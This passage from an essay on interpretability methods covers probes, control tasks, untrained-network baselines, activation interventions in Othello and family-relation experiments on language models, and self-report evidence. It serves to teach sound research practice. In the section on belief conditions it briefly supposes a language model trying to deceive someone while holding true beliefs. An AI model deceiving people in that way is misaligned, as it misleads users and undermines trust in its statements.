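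If she labels the activations by the moves that follow them, the explanation becomes circular again. The probe will find whatever distinguishes the activations before left moves from those before right moves. If she calls this "the belief that the goal is on the left" and cites it to explain a left move, she has defined the belief as whatever produces left moves, just like the experimenter who defined a rat's expectation by its left turn. A probe near the output could hardly fail to predict the moves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model's prediction of the next word depends solely on the final layer's activations at the last position. The network's last step turns those activations into a prediction, and a probe could learn to copy that step.

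A probe trained on moves can still be useful. If it works on activations from well before the move, it predicts behaviour in advance, and testing it on new mazes avoids using the same data to train and test it. But its success doesn't show what the activations represent.

A researcher can train a probe on labels taken from the maze itself, which don't depend on the network's behaviour. But these labels record where the goal is, not where the network represents it. If the network wrongly represents the goal as being on the left, a probe that detects this will be marked wrong. So the researcher has to assume that the network usually represents the goal's location correctly, which is reasonable if it usually reaches the goal.

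A network's mistakes are the most interesting cases. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the goal's position from a maze-solving network's activations, using the correct positions as labels. She then tests it on new mazes where the goal is on the right but the network goes left. If the probe outputs "left" in most of these mazes, and "right" in similar mazes where the network goes right, she has evidence that the network misrepresented the goal. The probe couldn't have learned this pattern from the correct positions, or from the moves in the test, which weren't used to train it.

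### Selecting and testing on the same data

Good labels don't help if the researcher chooses what to report by looking at the results. Suppose she records 1,000 neurons while a rat makes 20 choices between left and right. None of the neurons is related to turning, and each is active on a random half of the trials. By chance, about 21 of them will match the rat's turns on at least 15 trials. If she selects these 21 and tests them on the same turns, she will report an accuracy of at least 75%, even though each would match only about ten of 20 new turns.

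In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this "double dipping". They applied widely used analysis methods to pure noise and obtained spurious effects. The mistake can be harder to see when some of the effect is real. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a simulated brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. If researchers locate the region by looking for places that respond more to A than to D, they tend to include places where noise raised the response to A. In the same data, the region then appears to respond more to A than to B (*p* < 0.01). The difference disappears when they use separate data to locate the region.

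Sorting neurons into groups can have the same effect as selecting them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in neurons' firing after a treatment, then divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet ones seem to have become more active and the busy ones less so. One would expect this even without treatment, because many of the neurons that seemed quiet happened to be firing less than usual when they were first measured.

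*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) has a similar problem in its behavioural results. Zeng and Wang gave people and models a task in which each of four nonsense words called for the answer "left" or "right". From time to time, all the correct answers reversed without warning. Someone who has worked out the rule can switch all four answers after one mistake, while someone who has memorised the answers has to relearn them one by one. Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy was above chance on the trial straight after the mistake. They then reported that accuracy on that trial in those sessions jumped to over 90% for people and about 80% for models. They took this jump as evidence that both had updated the whole rule at once, even though they had used accuracy on the same trial to select the sessions.

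Their main result, about the models' activations, doesn't have this flaw. In the sessions that showed inference, the activations represented the current rule more generally, so a probe trained under some conditions was better at recognising the rule under others. Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions without using the activations, so the sorting alone didn't guarantee this result.

### What the probe learns for itself

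A probe can do well on new sentences because it has learned the task, rather than because the network represents the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with labels that the network could not have learned. They randomly assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech, so "dog", for example, might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

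| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict real parts of speech about equally well, but the large nonlinear one predicts nonsense labels nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the network. Considering selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most informative. With a linear probe, the first layer of this network gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe may be able to identify the word being processed more easily from the first layer, which helps it to memorise.

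*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged this measure after testing another kind of probe. The probe scored 74% on the random labels, which made it look unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due only to the probe. That assumption looks doubtful because the labels depend on the word, and the activations contain information about which word it is. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how short a description of the labels can be given the activations, which penalises memorising without needing random labels.

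Researchers still use control tasks, and some probes pass them easily. In one task from *Refit the Probe* (2026), much like the box with a button and a lamp, a network has to track whether a count is odd or even. Probes read this from the activations with at least 99.97% accuracy. Control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, so the first probes clearly didn't learn the answers on their own.

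A control tests only the alternative explanation it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations, taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will help it recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore compares each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, and all 50 real probes do better. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but shuffling can't make the labels independent of the model's own answers, which they are derived from.

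If nearly all the true statements in a data set are also widely believed, a probe for truth would have high selectivity even on a network that represents only what people widely believe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity shows that the network "genuinely encodes the target property". To distinguish truth from popular belief, the researcher needs statements that are true but not widely believed, just as the experimenter with the rat had to change the lamps.

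### Probes on untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity was related to the photographs, because the researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on the language model BERT. The paper sets BERT's weights at random, so that the model has learned nothing, and feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe can still separate favourable sentences from unfavourable ones more often than chance.

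A network with random weights still turns each word into a particular list of numbers, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with unfavourable reviews, even though the network has no information about what "awful" means.

An untrained copy of the network is therefore a much better comparison than guessing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network trained to design molecules. Probes could read several chemical properties from it, but they could read all of them about as well from an untrained network of the same design. The largest improvement from training was 0.036, for a molecule's flexibility. The improvement was only 0.005 for its suitability as a drug, and the untrained network was slightly better for its size. Testing only the trained network might have led researchers to conclude that it had learned chemistry.

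Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes. They break activations down into many features, each active on only a few inputs, and researchers often use a language model to describe what the features stand for. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these descriptions scored about the same for trained and randomised networks.

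However, *SAEBench* (2025) notes that linear probes usually do substantially worse on untrained language models than on trained ones. Comparing trained and untrained networks therefore shows which of the probes' successes depend on something the network learned, without discrediting probes in general.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that a probe's score means little without both a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well one can predict the property from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is how well one can predict it from the whole input. A natural way to combine them is

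share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0.60 is halfway from a floor of 0.50 to a ceiling of 0.70, but only about 5% of the way from a floor of 0.58 to a ceiling of 0.95.

### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for something like Tolman's maps in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It had to reach the goal by the shortest route, and it reasoned in words before each move. The grids ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and in layout from fully open to mazes.

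Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before and just after the model's reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what was in a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. By applying the probe to every square, they could draw a map. The training labels came from the grid, so the map was independent of the model's moves.

On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear one 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. The comparison doesn't really support this, because they supplied each square's coordinates as an input alongside the activations. A linear probe computes separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates, then adds them. For any given grid, the activations add the same amount to the score for "wall" in every square, so they can't make "wall" more likely in one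 square than in another. This linear probe could not reproduce a map of scattered walls even if the activations stored it in the simplest possible way. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

The figure of 75.7% also needs a baseline. In the sample grids, walls run round the edge. In a fully open 11×11 grid of this kind, a rule that called the edge squares walls and all the others open would get 119 of 121 squares right without using the activations. That rule would never find the model or the goal, but the probe was good at finding both. Even on 15×15 grids, its best guesses were less than two steps away on average. If the positions were spread evenly over the inside of the grid, always guessing the centre would miss by about 6.5 steps. So the activations contain rough information about where things are, but Arghal and colleagues report no comparison with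 an untrained network to show how much of this is due to training.

Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the maps could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. This is a good test, and labels from the world make it possible. But a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right, especially as two of the four directions are often equally good. They also report moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right in the real grid. Together, their figures imply that on 7×7 grids about 9% of moves were right only in the real grid and about 1% only on the decoded map. On 15×15 grids, both figures were about 13%. The decoded map therefore predicted the model's moves no better than the real grid did.

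The model may still have a map, because the probe itself makes mistakes. One could add errors to the real grids at the probe's error rate and see how many wrong moves the altered grids would explain, much as Vafa and colleagues added errors to correct taxi routes. Arghal and colleagues instead allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, and the probe's maps then fitted the model's moves better than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

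After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's activations shift from representing the grid towards selecting the next move. The information may also have still been available elsewhere, since a transformer can access the text of the grid at any step and the activations after the reasoning needn't contain a copy.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from its activations, using the moves the model made as labels. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Since the labels are the model's own moves, this shows that the activations help predict them, but not that the model has a plan. The decoder might have worked out a likely route from rough information about the grid. They argue that, if so, a larger decoder should have done better,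 and it didn't. This is some evidence against that explanation, although a larger decoder trained on only 3,000 routes might do worse for other reasons.

### Information that the system doesn't use

Suppose an experimenter straps a small camera to the head of a rat in a maze. Each part of the maze looks different, so she could probably train a probe to predict the rat's location from the pictures. The camera contains information about the rat's location, but the rat can't use it. A probe shows that information is available to the researcher, but that information is a representation only if it also guides the system's behaviour.

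The taxi network trained on random routes had a milder form of this problem, since its predictions didn't fully follow the location a probe could read from it. In the grid study, preliminary attempts to alter activations at a single layer never changed the model's move, so the model may not use the rough map that the probe found there to choose its moves.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what more a state needs before it makes sense to call it a belief. They look inside language models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't work on them. Ramsey's gambles, for instance, only work if the bettor wants the prize, and a language model can't collect one. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

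The accuracy condition requires the beliefs a probe reads to be mostly true on subjects where we'd expect the model to be right, because otherwise they couldn't help explain why the model does so well. Accuracy isn't enough, because researchers can only test it with settled facts, and true statements of this kind tend to share other properties that a probe could detect instead, such as being easy to check online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on statements like "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein found that when they added statements containing "not", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained it on other negative statements. The probe therefore wasn't detecting what the model took to be true.

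Coherence requires the beliefs to fit together. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, the probe should show that it strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France, and rewording a statement shouldn't change the result. A researcher can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probe's probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough, because a probe might instead find what most Westerners believe, which could be just as coherent as what the model believes.

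Uniformity means that one method of reading beliefs should work for every subject, from cities to arithmetic. A researcher could then use it where she doesn't know the truth, which is where she most needs it. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activations separating true from false statements about cities differed when the statements were negative. Uniformity seems the least essential of the four conditions. A model might have beliefs about both cities and numbers even if it stored them in different ways, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they include this condition partly because it makes beliefs easier for us to find.

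The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state in deciding what to say. A state could meet the other three conditions and still have no effect on what the model says, like the camera on the rat's head. Use is the hardest condition to check, because the effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. A model that is trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will say different things.

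By these standards, the maps that Arghal and colleagues found fall short of being beliefs. They are accurate about roughly where the model and the goal are, and the same probe works on grids of every size. But they aren't very coherent, since the probe often places the model in several neighbouring squares at once. There is also little evidence that the model uses them, because its moves fit the real grid at least as well as they fit the maps.

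## Changing the internal state and predicting what follows

An experimenter can test whether a system uses the information that a probe can read from it by changing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. This also helps avoid circularity. An experimenter who sets an internal state herself doesn't need to infer it from the behaviour that follows, so she can use the state to explain that behaviour.

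But she knows for certain only what she physically changed, such as which neurons she activated or which numbers she altered. Saying that the altered state represents something is a further claim. If she kept trying changes until the network turned right, and then called the one that worked "the belief that the goal is on the right", she would again have defined a belief by the behaviour it was meant to explain.

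### Identify, change, predict, compare

To avoid this, she can identify the state on one set of data and change it on another. Suppose she finds a pattern of activations in some training mazes that occurs when the goal is on the right. She then takes new mazes with the goal on the left and adds the pattern to the network's activations. Before looking at the result, she predicts that the network will take the route that would lead to a goal on the right, even in mazes where that route starts with a step to the left. Predicting only that the behaviour will change is too weak, because damaging the network would also change its behaviour.

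She should also compare her change with random changes of the same size. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each activation, so changing two activations by 3 and 4 gives a size of 5. With 1,000 activations, a random change typically moves the network along the direction of her change by only about 1/√1,000 ≈ 3% of the random change's size. If her change sends the network to the right in 60% of mazes and random changes do so in 55%, she has shown little more than that disturbing the network causes mistakes. If random changes do so in only 5%, the direction of her change clearly matters.

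Random changes are a fairly weak comparison because changes in most directions may not affect the network's output. Comparing against changes to a different state that the network is known to use can be a harder test.

### A fear of the wrong cage

In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how researchers tag the neurons that are active during an experience, check that activating them is enough to make the animal recall it, and then activate them during a new event so that the animal connects the two.

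The experiment adapted a standard procedure described in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*. A rodent explores an unfamiliar cage for a minute or two and then receives a foot shock. When it returns to that cage later, it freezes. To create the false memory, the researchers tagged neurons that were active in a harmless cage. They then shocked the mice in a different cage while using light to activate the tagged neurons. Afterwards the mice showed fear in the harmless cage.

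According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, this worked with tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus, one part of the hippocampus, but not with those in CA1, another part. If the shocks had made the mice more fearful everywhere, the choice of neurons shouldn't have mattered.

The explanation isn't circular, because the researchers tagged the neurons before the mice had any reason to freeze. But what the mice remembered is less clear. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* calls the result a "hybrid" memory and notes that artificial activation may not have the same content as natural recall. The mice might have associated the shock with a mixture of the two cages.

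### Licking in the wrong place

A later experiment used place cells, whose activity researchers can interpret in more detail. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To get sugar water, a mouse had to wait in a reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. It failed the trial if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end. The mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

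In each session, Robinson and colleagues recorded about 600 neurons for 15 minutes and found about 140 place cells among them. They picked out the cells active in the reward zone and those active near the start. Later in the session, they used light to activate one group for a second whenever the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track. If activity in the reward-zone cells helps the mouse work out where it is, activating them should make it lick too early.

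| Neurons activated | Sessions | Licking compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | 12 | Increased (*p* = 0.0098) |
| Place cells for the start | 9 | No increase (*p* = 1) |
| Neurons that weren't place cells | 10 | No increase (*p* = 0.49) |
| None | 12 | No increase (*p* = 0.84) |

The third row is the closest equivalent to a random change. More neurons responded in those sessions than when Robinson and colleagues activated place cells, so general excitement of the hippocampus can't explain the licking. The place-cell effect is impressive because only about 14 of the targeted cells responded in a typical session. Activating cells for the start made the mice run past the reward zone more often than activating the reward-zone cells did, as one would expect if the mice had lost track of how far they had come.

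The results don't settle whether the cells represent a location. The mice were already slowing down and licking in the reward zone during the recordings used to choose the cells, so they might represent "sugar is available" or "time to lick" instead. Robinson and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities by identifying the cells before teaching the mouse where to lick. If activating the cells still produced licking, they could hardly have represented licking from the start.

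### Changing one disc on a board

With neural networks, an experimenter can make much more precise changes. In an early example, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained a transformer on 20 million random games of Othello to predict legal moves. They then trained a nonlinear probe to predict the contents of each square from the transformer's activations. The probe misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the activations came from an untrained network.

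To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed. They had to do this at several layers in turn, because later layers can still retrieve unaltered information about earlier moves. This may be one reason Arghal and colleagues couldn't alter a language model's moves in a grid by changing a single layer.

Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so the altered board gives a precise prediction. If it allows eight moves, those eight should now be the network's top choices. Li and colleagues counted an error for each legal move missing from the top choices and each illegal move among them. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. They also tried 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors,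 compared with 2.59.

The impossible boards are the better test, because the network can't have memorised which moves follow them. A random change of the same size would have been a useful further comparison. But merely disturbing the network seems unlikely to produce almost exactly the right moves for a board absent from its training.

### Three names and two relationships

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) look for cognitive maps, an idea from Tolman's 1948 article, in language models. They gave 11 models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about a relationship that the text only implied, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The 14 kinds of problem included family trees, comparisons of height and age, directions between buildings, and genes that activate or repress one another. The models had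 no special training or worked examples.

The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Those with more than about 10 billion could usually infer the unstated relationships. They did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on anything they had learned about particular names.

Qin and colleagues then tested how the models stored the relationships. They recorded a model's activations for two texts, combined parts of the two sets, and had the model answer questions using the combination. In one experiment, the second text was "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". They replaced the activations for the first mention of Beth with those for the first mention of Eve.

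The model treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken over Beth's role in the other family. If the model had stored "has mother Daisy" as a fact attached to Eve, it should still have treated Daisy as Eve's mother. The result suggests that the model represents the roles separately from the names that fill them.

The two parts seem to add together:

activations for a name in a role ≈ name part + role part

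Qin and colleagues tested this by recording the models' activations for the same name when it belonged to the first person in one text and the last person in another. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, which cancelled the name and left the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to the first name in a new text and subtracted it from the last name, the models answered as if those two people had swapped places. This is a strong test because the difference was measured with one name and predicted the answers about two others. The swap worked in most settings, except for some of the ordering problems.

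### Links or locations

Tolman's phrase "field map" suggests that everything has a position in a single layout. A model could similarly give each person a position in the family as it reads. Carol's position would then already show that she is two generations below Alice. Or the model could store only the links from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and combine them when someone asks a question.

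Qin and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with two texts that differed only in the first relationship:

- Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
- Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

In the first text Carol is Alice's granddaughter, and in the second she is Alice's sister. The researchers copied the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second text into the first. If those activations contained Carol's position in the whole family, the model should treat her as Alice's sister. If they contained only her link to Beth, it should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

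The answers generally fitted the links across tasks and models, with exceptions mostly in the family trees. For instance, when the researchers swapped the two texts, one model's answers to some questions fitted a position carried over with Carol, but its answer to another question about the same combined activations fitted the links. The models therefore seem to store some information about positions too, but rely on it less.

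### Implanting a false memory

A transformer retrieves information about earlier words through pairs of keys and values. The key determines when the model retrieves something, and the value is what it retrieves. Qin and colleagues reasoned that to answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model must use Beth's name to find her role, follow the link to her mother's role, and then find the name attached to that role. So it should need some pairs that lead from names to roles and others from roles to names.

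To find these pairs, they gradually removed information about names from the keys and values, each time choosing those that seemed to matter least. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they could remove this information from about 99% of the keys and values before performance fell much. They then replaced the remaining values that led from Alice's role to her name with the corresponding values for Daisy from another text.

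After the edit, the model still answered "Beth" when asked who Alice's daughter was, but answered "Daisy" when asked who Beth's mother was. No family tree can make both answers true, but Qin and colleagues' account predicts this combination. Similar edits had predictable effects in other models and tasks, although some ordering problems gave unexpected results. Qin and colleagues suspect that keys and values outside the selected set contain some of the same information. At some stages of the search, the model could answer questions using either the selected set or everything outside it, so the selected pairs are sufficient but not necessary.

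The false memory is also good evidence because the researchers chose the pairs for their role in producing correct answers, then used them to predict a specific wrong answer.

### What kind of map?

These results support calling the stored relationships a cognitive map in the broad sense, since they relate items to one another and guide answers the model was never trained to give. The results also fill a gap that Tolman's critics found in his theory, because Qin and colleagues describe what the map contains and how the model uses it to produce an answer, and can predict what happens when they change one part.

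But the word "map" can suggest more than the evidence supports. The links in these models are like a list of which railway stations are next to each other, which is enough to plan a journey but not to find a short cut like the one in the sunburst maze.

The false memory is more like an atlas with an index at the back. If someone pastes "Daisy" over "Alice" on the page but leaves the index alone, a reader who looks up Alice still finds the right place and can follow the line to Beth. A reader who starts from Beth and follows the line back finds Daisy. So contradictory answers may come only from a wrong label, rather than from a contradiction in the underlying layout.

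The texts contained just three people or things and two relationships. With so few, storing links and combining them later takes hardly any work. A model might use positions more when it has to track 30 places in a city, so it would be premature to conclude that language models in general don't have maps with coordinates.

### Routes the network doesn't normally use

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three internal activations:

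*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. *h*₁ contains the input but has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1). An experimenter wants the network to behave as if the input were 5, when the activations would be (5, 0, 5). She changes only the combination *h*₁ + *h*₂, raising it from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

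Her change has worked perfectly because it used the information in *h*₁ to switch on *h*₂, which the network never uses. She might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in *h*₁ + *h*₂ and uses it from there.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction in the activations that would make the model favour "John" when they replaced its value with the value from a sentence with the names in the other order. They did this in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and in the main channel that carries information between layers. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the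 model, on average, preferred the wrong name.

| What they replaced | Minor layer | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 124% |
| The direction they found | 47% | 141% |

In the minor layer, replacing one direction had a large effect, but replacing all the activations made the correct answer slightly stronger. If the model normally used that direction, replacing all the activations should also have had a large effect. Makelov and colleagues also removed the part of the direction that can't affect the model's output. Removing it shouldn't matter if the rest carries the information, but the effect fell from 47% to 14%. A similar check in the main channel left most of the effect in place.

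Makelov and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that the minor layer contains both the information and a second signal that normally cancels it, because their results suggest that if it did, almost every such layer would have to contain a cancelling pair.

The objection therefore doesn't rule out interventions, but it calls for extra checks. The danger is greatest when researchers search for whatever change produces the desired output. Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello network's activations until the probe's output changed, so the resulting activations may have been unlike any that occur in a normal game. In most of their experiments, Qin and colleagues instead moved whole sets of activations that the model had produced while reading real texts, though the combinations were still artificial. Robinson and colleagues checked that the place cells responded less strongly to light than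 they did when the mouse ran through the matching part of the track, which makes it less likely that the light pushed the cells into an abnormal state.

### A translation that fits any network

To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers often translate the network's activations into the algorithm's quantities, change one quantity, and translate back. They then check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on how complicated the translation can be, this test can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task.

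Their theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that no layer loses any information about the input. Every layer must be able to produce every output with suitable activations, and the network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for many real networks.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the translation can itself compute what the algorithm computes. If the activations preserve the whole input, a complicated enough translation can recover that input, compute what the algorithm would do after the change, and output activations that produce that answer. Anderson made a similar but less troubling argument about mental images, in which a reversible translation made two theories predict the same responses.

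In practice, the problem extends even to networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models, with random weights, on the sentences about two people. Using a flexible translation, they matched these models perfectly to an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. The match held for sentences that they hadn't used to find the translation.

A natural reply is to allow only simple translations. When Sutter and colleagues used linear ones, the match with a 410-million-parameter model improved roughly as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only by the end of training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. Allowing only linear translations may therefore miss something real, even though allowing any translation lets a researcher find whatever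 she is looking for.

The theorem also shows only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data. For another task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that starts by copying part of the input. Even their flexible translation did no better than about 50%, which they attributed to its limited size. This is somewhat reassuring, but the success with random models shows that researchers can't count on such failures.

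The objection is most serious when researchers train the translation to produce the outputs they then count as success. Li and colleagues trained their probe on the contents of the board, not on the network's moves, so the network's correct moves after a change confirmed a real prediction. Their probe was nonlinear, which leaves some room for doubt, although *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later argued that the same network represents the board linearly. Qin and colleagues mostly avoided the problem, because moving activations from one text to another, or adding the difference between two activations, doesn't require a trained translation.

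When researchers do need to train a translation, they could test it on a different kind of question. Suppose the translation makes the model say that John gave the drink to himself instead of to Mary. The researchers could keep the translation fixed and ask the model who has the drink now. If the model uses the quantity they changed, its answer should change as well. If the translation has only learned to produce the right name at the end of the first sentence, there is no particular reason to expect the second answer to be right.

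## Self-reports and visible reasoning as evidence

Unlike rats, people and language models can give self-reports, which are statements about their own internal states. Investigators still need indirect measurements, because a self-report is itself behaviour that has to be explained. Suppose a man says that he crossed the road because he believed the shop was open. The belief may have caused both the crossing and the answer, or he may have crossed out of habit and then given the reason people usually have for walking towards a shop. An investigator needs to know which happened before she can use his answer to explain his walk.

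### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it. Some of these denials may have been correct, since about a quarter of people would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had no effect, but they can't all have been correct.

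Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew was useless as a hint. All of them said the twirling had helped and the real hint hadn't.

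People can also report an influence too often. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the related answer from 10% to 20%. When asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for another, 2.44 times as many students reported one as the pairs had probably influenced.

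Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general theories about what influences choices. For example, someone who is asked why she named Tide as a detergent might say "My mother uses Tide", which is a sensible reason whether or not it was the cause. If they are right, an observer with the same theories should explain the choice about as well as the person who made it. According to Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Nisbett and Wilson did find that people were no more accurate than observers about which features of a situation had affected them.

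Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they thought people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of their statistical tests were unsuitable. The studies also concern the causes of choices, and someone who can't say why she prefers one pair of stockings may still report correctly that she is wondering about the price.

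### What someone was attending to

Ericsson and Simon argued that verbal reports are data like any other, so a psychologist needs a theory of how people produce them, just as weighing something requires at least a rudimentary theory of the balance. On their theory, people can report what they are attending to, or have just attended to, because it is still in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks people about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

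Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 45 in her head. She attends to 7 × 45 = 315 on the way to 765, so she can report both numbers. She probably can't report how she added 3 and 4 within a longer sum, because she recalls the answer without any steps. Practice also makes steps harder to report, because people stop attending to them as a skill becomes automatic.

Specific details that fit the task are much better evidence than agreement with a suggestion. If an experimenter asks a participant whether she worked out 7 × 45 first, the participant could say "yes" without remembering anything about it. But if she says "315" unprompted while thinking aloud, it is hard to explain how she got the number unless she calculated it.

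This theory explains the stockings if people didn't attend to where the pairs were. But the explanation would be circular if the only evidence for this was their failure to report position. A psychologist could get separate evidence by recording eye movements, or by working out which intermediate results a task requires. Ericsson and Simon admit to "something of a bootstrap operation", because they need a model of thinking to interpret the reports that are supposed to test it. They try to limit this problem by assuming only what most theories of memory and attention have in common.

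### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested language models much as one would compare a person with an observer. They asked a model to predict, without writing out any reasoning, how it would behave in a hypothetical situation. For example, it had to predict the second letter of its answer if it were asked to continue a list of animals. They then gave it the list and checked its prediction.

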